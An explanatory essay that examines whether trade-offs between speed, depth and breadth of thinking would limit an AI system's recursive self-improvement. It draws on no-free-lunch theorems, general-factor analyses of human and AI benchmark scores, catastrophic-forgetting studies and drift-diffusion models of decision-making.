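# Trade-offs between speed, depth and breadth of thinking, and whether they limit an AI system's self-improvement

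## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in AI ability, driven by AI systems that help to build more capable successors. One objection to the idea is that a system trying to improve itself would face trade-offs between speed, depth and breadth of thinking. Longer reasoning delays the answer, and a larger store of knowledge means each step of thought takes more computation. The system could become faster, more thorough or more knowledgeable, but it could not quickly become all three at once, so its growth would stay modest. The objection applies to AI an engineer's maxim that improving a thing in one respect means giving something up in another. The writer Kevin Kelly extended this maxim to minds in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, as did the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a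 free lunch*.

The disputed idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

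Good left the repetition implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly describes a self-improvement loop, in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. The term applies even if humans still do nearly all the work, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. How quickly a loop can run depends heavily on its generation time, which is the time one round takes.

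The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of greater intelligence in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. The guide gives the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

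Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. A system slower than a typical human mind would not qualify, however intelligent it was.

The three forms are good at different tasks, but Bostrom thought that each could eventually lead to the others. This matters for the objection because, if he is right, a system that is outstanding in one respect need not improve itself evenly. It could use that advantage to build a successor that is strong in other respects.

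### Speed, depth, breadth and quality

Speed is the number of steps of thought a system completes one after another per unit of time. If two people do the same long division by the same method, and one writes a line every two seconds and the other every four, the first is twice as fast. Depth is the amount of step-by-step reasoning a system does on one problem before answering. A chess player who works out a line ten moves ahead goes deeper than one who checks only the opponent's next reply. Breadth is how much a system knows and how many subjects it is competent in. A family doctor who sees a rash, a broken wrist and a case of depression in one morning needs more breadth than a surgeon who operates only on hands. Quality is how good the answers are, regardless of how long they took, so a correct diagnosis counts the same whether it took a minute or a week.

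Quality therefore results partly from depth and breadth. Speed contributes less directly, by allowing more depth in the same time. The wait for an answer equals depth divided by speed, so thinking for longer lengthens the wait without slowing the individual steps. A system that takes 10,000 steps at 50 steps a second answers after 200 seconds. At 100 steps a second, it could answer after 100 seconds or take 20,000 steps in the same 200 seconds. So the trade-off people usually call "speed against depth" is between a prompt answer and depth.

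Breadth is also connected with speed, as Good noticed early. Good estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer of the 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty, but finding the right one was hard. Good thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to do this, with huge numbers of components working at the same time, even though computers seemed likely to pulse about a million times faster than the brain.

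### How a language model is trained and run

Most of the evidence about trade-offs in AI comes from language models, so this paragraph explains briefly how they work. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. It stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, often many billions. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

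Writing a single answer is serial work, meaning that its steps must wait for earlier steps, because each token depends on the tokens before it. A second copy of the model therefore does not help the first finish sooner. The second copy can do parallel work, such as answering another question or attempting the same one independently. Speed here means the number of tokens per second in one stream of text, so a thousand copies produce a thousand times as much text at the same speed.

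Training sets the model's parameters, which start out as random numbers. The model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. In later stages developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way can learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Breadth comes mainly from the number of parameters and the training text.

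Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it uses is called inference compute. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during inference. Its design also roughly fixes the amount of computation per token, so the usual way to make a model think harder about a question is to have it write more reasoning tokens. A developer with a limited number of chips has to divide them between training the next model and running the current one.

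A rough calculation shows how model size and depth of thinking compete for computation during inference. A model that uses all its parameters for every token performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters can write 10,000 tokens with the same number of operations. The calculation leaves out the operations needed to process earlier text again, which increase as the text gets longer. It also does not measure how well either model answers. The larger model will probably do better on a question of obscure fact, while the 10,000 tokens may be more useful on a long logical puzzle.

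### On the frontier and inside it

Economists and engineers describe such situations with a Pareto frontier, the set of achievable combinations in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. For example, a hypothetical machine might have 1,000 units of computation for each answer. Each reasoning step uses one unit of computation per unit of model size, which is a rough measure of breadth. The machine can have a size of 10 and take 100 steps, a size of 20 and take 50, or a size of 50 and take 20. These combinations all use the full 1,000 units and lie on the frontier.

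| System | Size (breadth) | Steps (depth) | Cost of a step, per unit of size | Computation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the frontier | 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B, inside the frontier | 20 | 30 | 1 | 600 |
| B without the waste | 25 | 40 | 1 | 1,000 |
| A with a better design | 25 | 80 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

System A can increase its size or its number of steps only by reducing the other. If its builders double its size to 40, it can take only 25 steps. System B is the same size as A but takes only 30 steps, because 400 units go to waste while its chips wait for data. If its builders remove this waste, B can increase both, growing to a size of 25 and taking 40 steps. Good remarked on a similar problem, the great waste in a machine that has only a small proportion of its components active at any one time.

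A better design moves the frontier itself. Suppose that a new method halves the computation needed for each step. A had no slack under the old design, but it can now move to a size of 25 with 80 steps, which improves on its old position on both axes. The trade-off remains, since doubling the size to 50 would still halve the steps to 40, although the old design allowed only 20 steps at that size. Doubling the available computation would have shifted the frontier just as far. A trade-off therefore holds at fixed resources and a fixed design, and a claim about one means little unless both are specified.

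A system can be on the frontier of its own design and still be far inside the frontier of what physics allows. A reader who replied to Hoel's essay at The Intrinsic Perspective made this distinction by comparing the limit to the speed of light, which constrains every machine but still allows machines that are very fast on a human scale.

### Four premises

With these terms the objection becomes an argument with four premises:

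1. Speed, depth and breadth trade off against one another.
2. A self-improving system is at or near the frontier, so it has little slack to use up.
3. The frontier does not move outward fast enough to make up for this.
4. Self-improvement needs the very components that compete, so the system cannot simply sacrifice one of them.

The conclusion needs all four premises. A system with plenty of slack can improve on every axis for some time even if the trade-offs are severe, and a system on a fast-moving frontier can do so until the frontier stops moving. If AI research turned out to need little breadth, a self-improving system could give up breadth without harming the loop. Each premise can also be partly true, and weaker versions support a weaker conclusion, such as that trade-offs would slow a loop without stopping it.

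Testing whether the components trade off requires controlled experiments that keep the budget and the design constant and vary one thing. For example, people can answer the same questions under longer and shorter deadlines, or models of different sizes can run on the same chips. Comparisons without these controls can mislead. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival can build a larger model and also give it longer to think, so breadth and depth may rise together across companies even though each company must choose between them when dividing up its own chips.

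Repeated improvements in speed, depth or breadth that don't worsen the other two suggest that a system is still short of the frontier. So does hardware that sits idle much of the time. For human minds, the distance from the frontier depends on what evolution selected for and how energy needs and skull size constrained it. According to the essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kelly's and Hoel's arguments both assume that human minds are already close to the best available balance.

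The evidence on how fast the frontier moves is historical. It covers how fast the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen, how fast chips have improved, and how much AI has added to either. Past rates may not apply to a self-improvement loop, because there the AI itself pushes the frontier outward. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways this could happen. In one, robots build chip factories, which supply the chips for better AI, which then designs better robots. The paper adds that all such feedback loops have built-in time lags.

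These rates are hard to interpret. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that recent mathematical models of the loop have often tracked the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computation, because intelligence is so hard to measure. A rise in efficiency moves the frontier, but it does not directly show how much more intelligent the systems on that frontier can become.

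Whether self-improvement needs all the competing components depends on what AI research consists of. The evidence comes from studies of which research tasks need long chains of reasoning, wide knowledge or a quick reply, and whether one system has to supply all of these at once. Good expected different components to do different parts of the work. The ultraintelligent machine Good described in 1965 would have a large conventional computer for the more formal operations and an information store of great capacity and "comparatively slow speed", because Good estimated that the two would add little to the total cost.

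## Whether being better at one thing means being worse at another

The claim that speed, depth and breadth compete is a special case of a broader idea, that a mind can get better at one thing only by getting worse at others. Kelly and Hoel both argued for the broader idea in 2017, Kelly from engineering and Hoel from evolution and a theorem about search.

### Many dimensions and an impossible organism

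In an essay at The Technium, Kelly argues against picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, geniuses higher up and superhuman machines above them. Kelly describes a mind as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each with its own scale. A squirrel, though dim in most other respects, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

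Kelly bases the trade-off on an engineer's maxim, "You can only have tradeoffs." On this view, a mind that does everything will lose to a specialist in the specialist's field, much as a Swiss army knife cuts worse than a good knife. Kelly compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. Kelly therefore expects AI to branch into many unfamiliar kinds of mind, including one like a human's that answers faster and a slow one with a vast memory, "dim but extremely wide". Kelly's essay includes no measurements showing that a mind with a wider memory has to be dimmer.

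Hoel called the idea the "no free lunch principle" and illustrated it with an imaginary superorganism that is fitter in every habitat than the species already living there. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argued that one can define such a creature but not build it, because a change that helps an organism in one environment will often, perhaps always, harm it in others. Hoel also argued that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in television static, tell a funny story and factor enormous numbers. Hoel's evidence from AI was that networks trained on one task did badly on others, and that in one study no game-playing program did well across a whole collection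 of computer games.

That evidence is now dated. In an updated version of the essay, Hoel concedes that individual AI agents now do very well at multiple tasks without switching between separate modules. Hoel now expects AI with roughly human generality within a lifetime, though still not a true superintelligence. The superorganism is also a very demanding standard, since it must beat every specialist at once. An AI system could improve on its predecessor at every task that matters and still lose to some specialist at each of them.

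### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Hoel took the name of the principle from a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of places to search, each holding one of a finite number of values. A problem is any assignment of values to places. A search algorithm examines one place after another and may use the values it has found so far to choose the next place. Only places it has not examined before count. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms a and b, any number m of examined places and any list d of m values,

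Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the values in d, in that order, when it examines m places in problem f. Because the two sums are equal for every list, any score that depends only on the values found has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others, and the gains and losses cancel.

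An example with just three boxes shows this. Each box is either empty or full, so there are eight possible arrangements. The aim is to find a full box by opening as few boxes as possible. One searcher opens them from left to right, the other from right to left. If all the boxes are empty, both searchers stop after opening all three.

| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Openings, left to right | Openings, right to left |
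|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | full | 1 | 1 |
| full | full | empty | 1 | 2 |
| full | empty | full | 1 | 1 |
| full | empty | empty | 1 | 3 |
| empty | full | full | 2 | 1 |
| empty | full | empty | 2 | 2 |
| empty | empty | full | 3 | 1 |
| empty | empty | empty | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **14** | **14** |

Both searchers average 14/8, or 1.75, openings, and so does a searcher who uses any other order. Choosing the next box based on what the earlier ones contained does no better. If box 1 is empty, four arrangements remain, and boxes 2 and 3 are each full in two of them, so opening box 1 gives no information about the others.

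A formula in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* confirms the total. If n of N boxes are full, a search takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) openings on average. That is 2 openings for each of the three arrangements with one full box, 4/3 for each of the three with two, and 1 for the arrangement with three. These add up to 11, and the three openings in the last row, where no box is full, bring the total to 14.

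The result changes if the boxes are filled in a pattern. Suppose whoever fills them always starts from the right and fills at least one. Only three arrangements are possible: box 3 full, boxes 2 and 3 full, or all three full. The searcher who starts on the right always succeeds at the first opening, while the one who starts on the left needs three, two and one openings, an average of two across the three arrangements. A searcher who did not know the pattern could learn it in a few rounds and do better in every later one.

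Igel and Toussaint show that when every problem in a restricted set is equally likely, all algorithms still perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". In the example, this means that swapping the contents of any two boxes always gives an arrangement in the set. The three arrangements with exactly one full box meet this condition, and every order of opening takes two openings on average. The right-filled arrangements don't, because swapping boxes 2 and 3 when only box 3 is full gives an arrangement outside the set. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements of three boxes are closed under permutation, and with four boxes only 31 of 65,535 are.

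Real problems are not sets drawn at random, so those fractions alone prove little about practice. Igel and Toussaint therefore also examined ordinary kinds of structure. They showed, for instance, that the condition fails if neighbouring places cannot differ in value by the largest amount possible. A small change in oven temperature, for example, rarely turns a perfect cake into the worst possible one, and most problems of interest are limited in the same way.

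Wolpert has since warned against reading the theorem as a description of reality. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that the uniform average over all problems is a tool for proving other results, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. In an example from Wolpert, one scientist tests several learning methods on held-out data and adopts the best, while another runs the same tests and adopts the worst. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, the two do equally well on unseen cases. People would still prefer the first scientist's approach because they assume that past success helps predict future success. Wolpert also cautions that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which algorithm suits them.

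*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that a single learner with a preference for simplicity can do well in many unrelated fields, because data from those fields tends to be simple. The researchers measured the structure in data by how far a computer program can compress it. Almost all possible datasets are close to random noise, which can't be compressed or learned from, but real datasets compress well. They then took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels and gave them to networks designed for recognising images. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, and the researchers proved mathematical guarantees of this. Language models also favoured simple sequences over complicated ones, even before training, when their parameters were random.

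The theorem has even less bearing on speed. Wolpert and Macready counted only the distinct places examined and left clock time out of their results. On any problem, a searcher who opens boxes in the same order but twice as fast finds the same contents in half the time. The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation an algorithm uses to choose its next step. It therefore cannot show that faster thinking must be shallower or that wider knowledge must make thinking slower.

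### The looser principle

Hoel recognised that the theorem averages over every possible problem regardless of how likely each one is, so he relied on a looser principle that was supposed to hold across evolution, learning and engineering. Such a principle could be true even though the theorem does not imply it. For example, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, describes the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting in themselves, because nobody needs a mind that does well in all environments, but raises the possibility that a mind that does well across many fields might still be very hard to build.

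The post's example scores a mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get its overall power. Suppose minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder should choose the extreme specialist, even though multiplying the scores favours balanced minds. Suppose also that joining two specialists, (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5), yields only (21, 21, 5) because they interfere with each other. The combination has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. These results depend on the assumptions about how hard each mind is to build and how much the specialists interfere. A reader raised humans as a difficult case, because they learned chemical engineering and programming although evolution had shaped their brains for neither.

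Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend the most recent version of the principle in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will outperform it. They also point to "negative transfer", in which training on one task harms performance on another because the two compete for the same parameters or require opposite changes to them. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it at predicting protein shapes.

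The argument from finite resources assumes that tasks have nothing in common, but a system that has learned algebra does not have to learn it again for physics or economics. A useful AI system also faces a limited range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for an exception that greatly weakens their conclusion as an objection to self-improvement. A broad system might match the specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, as some large language models already do. They present this as evidence for specialisation, which it is, but the system as a whole remains broad.

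The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had publicly argued over the same point with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he denied that this makes generality an illusion, arguing that the brain's basic architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The two positions are largely compatible. LeCun is right that people play chess poorly by the standard of machines. Trade-offs arise because time, memory and data are limited, so Hassabis's point does not show that a real system can avoid them.

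### Biological limits

Even if minds have many dimensions, one mind can be better than another on all of them. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answers Kelly with a baseball example. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, a good eye and powerful hitting, which are different skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of them. The amateur is so far inside the frontier that the professional gives up nothing by comparison. A reader objected that people know the components of centre fielding and can measure them, which is much harder with intelligence, but this makes the comparison difficult, not meaningless.

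*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* gives reasons to think that humans resemble the amateur. Many of the limits on human thinking come from the body. A larger brain needs more energy, sheds more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons might process information better, but human cortical neurons are already near the size at which they begin to fire at random. The connections between distant regions that seem to support general intelligence are especially resource-intensive, and in a big enough brain signals would take too long to cross. Evolution also selected humans for having offspring in a group, where being likeable can work better than being right, rather than for reasoning itself.

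The essay then argues that even if every gain requires a loss, as Hoel's principle holds, an AI has a lot it can give up, because it does not need the many abilities that serve only an animal's survival. It might also change the balance between its abilities from one task to the next. If good memory interfered with creativity, people would be stuck with the compromise they were born with, but an AI could perhaps reduce one while it used the other. The essay also suggests that human civilisation already comes close to being the superorganism, because people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to and tardigrades cannot do the same to people.

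This reply is persuasive about where human limits come from, but it does not measure how far away the limits of AI are. The author also admits that the skill of rearranging one's own abilities would be hard to build. The essay's most testable claim is that mental abilities correlate positively in most people, which seems to contradict a picture of abilities as sliders, where raising one mostly lowers the others.

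### How abilities vary together

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They measure this tendency by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if two scores rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. They also often combine many test scores into a general factor, or g, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the difference between people as a single number can. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the share that g captures at 40–60%. In one comparison, general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, so g does not depend much on the choice of tests.

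The factor is a statistical summary, and psychologists dispute its cause. Some identify it with a real property of the brain, such as its efficiency. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or that abilities strengthen each other during childhood. Any of these would produce positive correlations.

Speed follows the same pattern, but more weakly. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that people who were quicker at simple mental tasks scored higher on intelligence tests. The average correlation was about 0.24, so differences in speed account for about 6% of the differences in intelligence scores. *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences* (Deary, Der and Ford, 2001) found a closer connection in 900 Scottish adults in their fifties, with a correlation of 0.31 when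 participants pressed a single button at a signal and 0.49 when they had to choose among four. Neither study suggests that quick people think less well, but these tasks take about a second or less and measure speed only on easy decisions. On hard problems, able people can be slower to answer.

AI models show an even stronger general factor. Krakauer analysed models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor accounted for 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

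Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations almost regardless of how abilities are related. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, and warns of this effect. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer corrected for release dates and found that the general factor still accounted for 77% of the variation. All ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated, the weakest at 0.47.

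Krakauer nevertheless sees signs of trade-offs after subtracting the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from that pupil's five marks, the five remainders must add up to zero, so a pupil with a positive remainder in one subject must have a negative one in another. If the five remainders are equally variable, their correlations must average −0.25 even if there is no trade-off between the subjects. Krakauer's general factor weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it has nearly the same effect. The differences between particular pairs could still be meaningful. The remainders for competition mathematics and advanced science were positively correlated (0.59), while those for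 school arithmetic and advanced science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80).

Krakauer found that the general factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had begun to separate "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". One would expect this if developers had started to choose different points on a frontier. However, the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to establish a second factor.

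A larger collection of benchmarks gives a less extreme result. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks, using tests created since 2023 and estimating missing scores from similar models. One general dimension captured about half of the variation in scores. A second was on the border of statistical significance. Models at one end of it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five models at that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

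Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. One deep ability might improve everything when it rises, or developers might be improving many separate abilities at the same time, because customers want them all and the developers can pay for them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI counts the second dimension as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

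### Why two competing traits can rise together

Biologists found the same puzzle in animals. An animal that uses energy to produce eggs cannot use that energy for its own survival, yet in many populations the individuals that lay the most eggs also survive best. Van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986), in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources*, explained this with a model in which each individual acquires an amount of resources A and gives a share B to one trait and the rest to another. The traits therefore receive A × B and A × (1 − B). If A is fixed, giving more to one trait leaves less for the other. But A differs between individuals, and those with more can give more to both.

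The model works equally well for AI developers who divide a training budget between coding and mathematics. The first three developers in the table differ mainly in the size of their budgets, and the other three differ mainly in their priorities.

| Developer | Budget | Share for coding | Spent on coding | Spent on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
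| C | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| D | 95 | 80% | 76 | 19 |
| E | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| F | 105 | 20% | 21 | 84 |

Spending on coding and spending on mathematics have a correlation of 0.92 across companies A, B and C, and almost exactly −1 across D, E and F. Yet in each of the six companies, spending 10 more units on coding means spending 10 fewer on mathematics.

The sign of the correlation depends on whether budgets or priorities vary more. If the two are independent and the average share is b, the covariance between the two amounts, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

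b(1 − b) × (variance of A) − (variance of B) × (average of A²).

The first term grows as budgets become more unequal, and the second grows as priorities diverge. Suppose budgets average 100 with a standard deviation of 50, and the average share is one half. The first term is 0.25 × 2,500 = 625, and the average of A² is 12,500. If shares have a standard deviation of 0.1, the second term is 0.01 × 12,500 = 125 and the covariance is +500. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the second term is 1,125 and the covariance is −500.

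Positive correlations between abilities are therefore weaker evidence against Hoel than the "organic lunches" essay suggests. People differ in health, nutrition, schooling and harmful mutations, any of which could raise or lower many abilities together even if those abilities compete within each brain. AI models differ even more in their resources, since training budgets have grown and methods have improved from year to year. The general factor does rule out the cruder view that existing minds all have about the same total ability and differ mainly in how they divide it. But it is consistent both with trade-offs within each mind and with no trade-offs at all, and only a controlled experiment on a single system can show which is right.

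### Training one skill and testing the others

AI researchers can test whether improving one skill worsens others by training a model further on one skill and then repeating the tests it took before. This is nearly impossible to do with people. The model's scores on other skills often fall, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. All of a model's skills depend on the same parameters, so changes that help with a new task can worsen performance on old ones.

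Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, one by imitation of written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The version trained by imitation often lost general abilities. The version trained by reinforcement learning improved at mathematics and kept its other abilities, and some of its gains spread to other subjects.

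*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared language models that had reached similar performance on a new task, either through reinforcement learning or by imitating example answers. Reinforcement learning did much less damage to older skills. The best predictor of the damage was how far training had changed the model's behaviour on the new task. A task usually has many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends to settle on one close to what it already does, while a model that imitates someone else's answers may have to change much more.

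They tested this explanation with a small network that had learned both to recognise pictures of clothing and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even number, so the network could do the sorting correctly in many ways. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When they worked out which correct labels required the least change from the network's existing behaviour and trained it to imitate those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement. Imitation was therefore not harmful in itself. Much of the loss from ordinary imitation was avoidable and left the network short of the frontier, because it could have learned the same new skill while forgetting less.

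Some of the trade-off can remain even when developers use a training method that changes the model less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training language models on programming and mathematics: adjusting all the parameters, or using a technique that uses less memory and changes only a small set of added numbers. Models trained with the restricted technique kept more of their old abilities but generally learned less of the new subject. Hoel's principle predicts this kind of trade-off, although its size depends on the training method. Developers can also mix old material into the new training, which protects earlier skills but uses computation that could have gone to the new subject.

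## Buying better answers with more time

The trade-off between a quick answer and a good one is the easiest of the proposed trade-offs to test on a single mind, because an experimenter can ask the same person to hurry in one round and take care in the next. Psychologists have studied this trade-off since the late nineteenth century, mostly with tasks that have only two possible answers. In one common task, a person watches dots on a screen. Most of the dots move at random, but some drift together to the left or the right, and the person has to say which.

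### How evidence adds up to a decision

The drift-diffusion model describes such choices mathematically. It assumes the person keeps a running total of evidence, starting at zero. Signs of rightward motion raise the total and signs of leftward motion lower it. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate A, but random noise of strength c also pushes it up and down. Once the total reaches a threshold, a distance z from zero in either direction, the person stops and gives the answer on that side. A cautious person has a higher threshold than a hasty person.

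Sometimes the noise carries the total to the wrong side. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the share of wrong answers and the average time to decide:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so when the threshold is high, the time is close to z/A, the distance divided by the average rate. The table sets A and c to 1. Its last column is for the discussion of when to stop, which follows the table.

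| Threshold z | Error rate | Mean decision time | Cost of an error at which this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 208 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from about 12% to 2% and lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 1.93 units of time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds about as much time and again divides the error rate by about seven. But this second step prevents fewer than two mistakes per hundred decisions, compared with ten for the first, because few errors are left to remove.

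These rows lie on a Pareto frontier. If the two answers are equally likely and the evidence is equally good throughout, no other method reaches the same error rate in less time on average. The statisticians Barnard and Wald independently developed a step-by-step version of the rule during the Second World War. Part of its advantage comes from stopping early when the evidence is clear and continuing when it is not. A person who must always answer at a fixed time T has an error rate of Φ(−A√T/c), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. To reach a 1.8% error rate, this person needs 4.4 units of time on every question, while someone who can choose when to stop needs 1.93 on average.

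Changing the threshold moves a person along the frontier, while changing A moves the frontier itself. Suppose the dots become clearer, so that A doubles and the noise stays the same. The error rate depends only on Az/c², so half the old threshold now gives the same accuracy. The total has half as far to go and moves twice as fast, so the decision takes a quarter of the time. Running the same mental process at double speed only halves the time for the same accuracy, because the noise also builds up twice as fast (both A and c² double).

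### When to stop

The best threshold depends on how much a mistake matters. One way to find it is to minimize the average decision time plus q times the error rate, where q is the time lost to each error. When A and c are both 1, the condition Bogacz and colleagues give for the best threshold z becomes q = 2z + sinh(2z), where sinh(x) is half the difference between exp(x) and exp(−x). The last column of the table comes from this equation. Someone who loses 5.6 units of time to each mistake should use a threshold of 1 and accept being wrong 12% of the time. A threshold of 3 is worthwhile only if a mistake loses more than a hundred times as much time as an average answer takes at threshold 1.

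The calculation changes if the person answers one question after another and wants as many correct answers per hour as possible. After a mistake, the person loses only the chance of a reward on that question and the time spent waiting for the next one. A shorter wait between one decision and the start of the next question favors a lower threshold, and so faster decisions. With A and c still at 1, a threshold of 1 is best if the wait is 4.2 units of time, and a threshold of 2 is best only if the wait is about 29 units.

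People come fairly close to these rules. In one experiment that Bogacz and colleagues describe, participants chose thresholds near the ones that minimised their total cost. In another, participants favoured accuracy even though the experimenters had told them to maximise their reward. A 2026 study, *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, gave people a fixed stock of steps for gathering evidence and varied the rewards and penalties for their answers. People changed their stopping rules in response.

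The best stopping point also depends on the question. As *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains, a person should answer quickly if the signal is very clear, because a little evidence is enough, or if there is no signal at all, because waiting will not improve a guess. Questions between these extremes deserve the longest thought.

### Able people on hard problems

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, found that the link between speed and intelligence reverses on hard problems. Among 1,176 young adults, those with higher general intelligence scores did better on two simple speed tests (correlations of 0.43 and 0.25), which agrees with older research on reaction times. But they took longer to reach correct answers on 24 pattern puzzles with no time limit.

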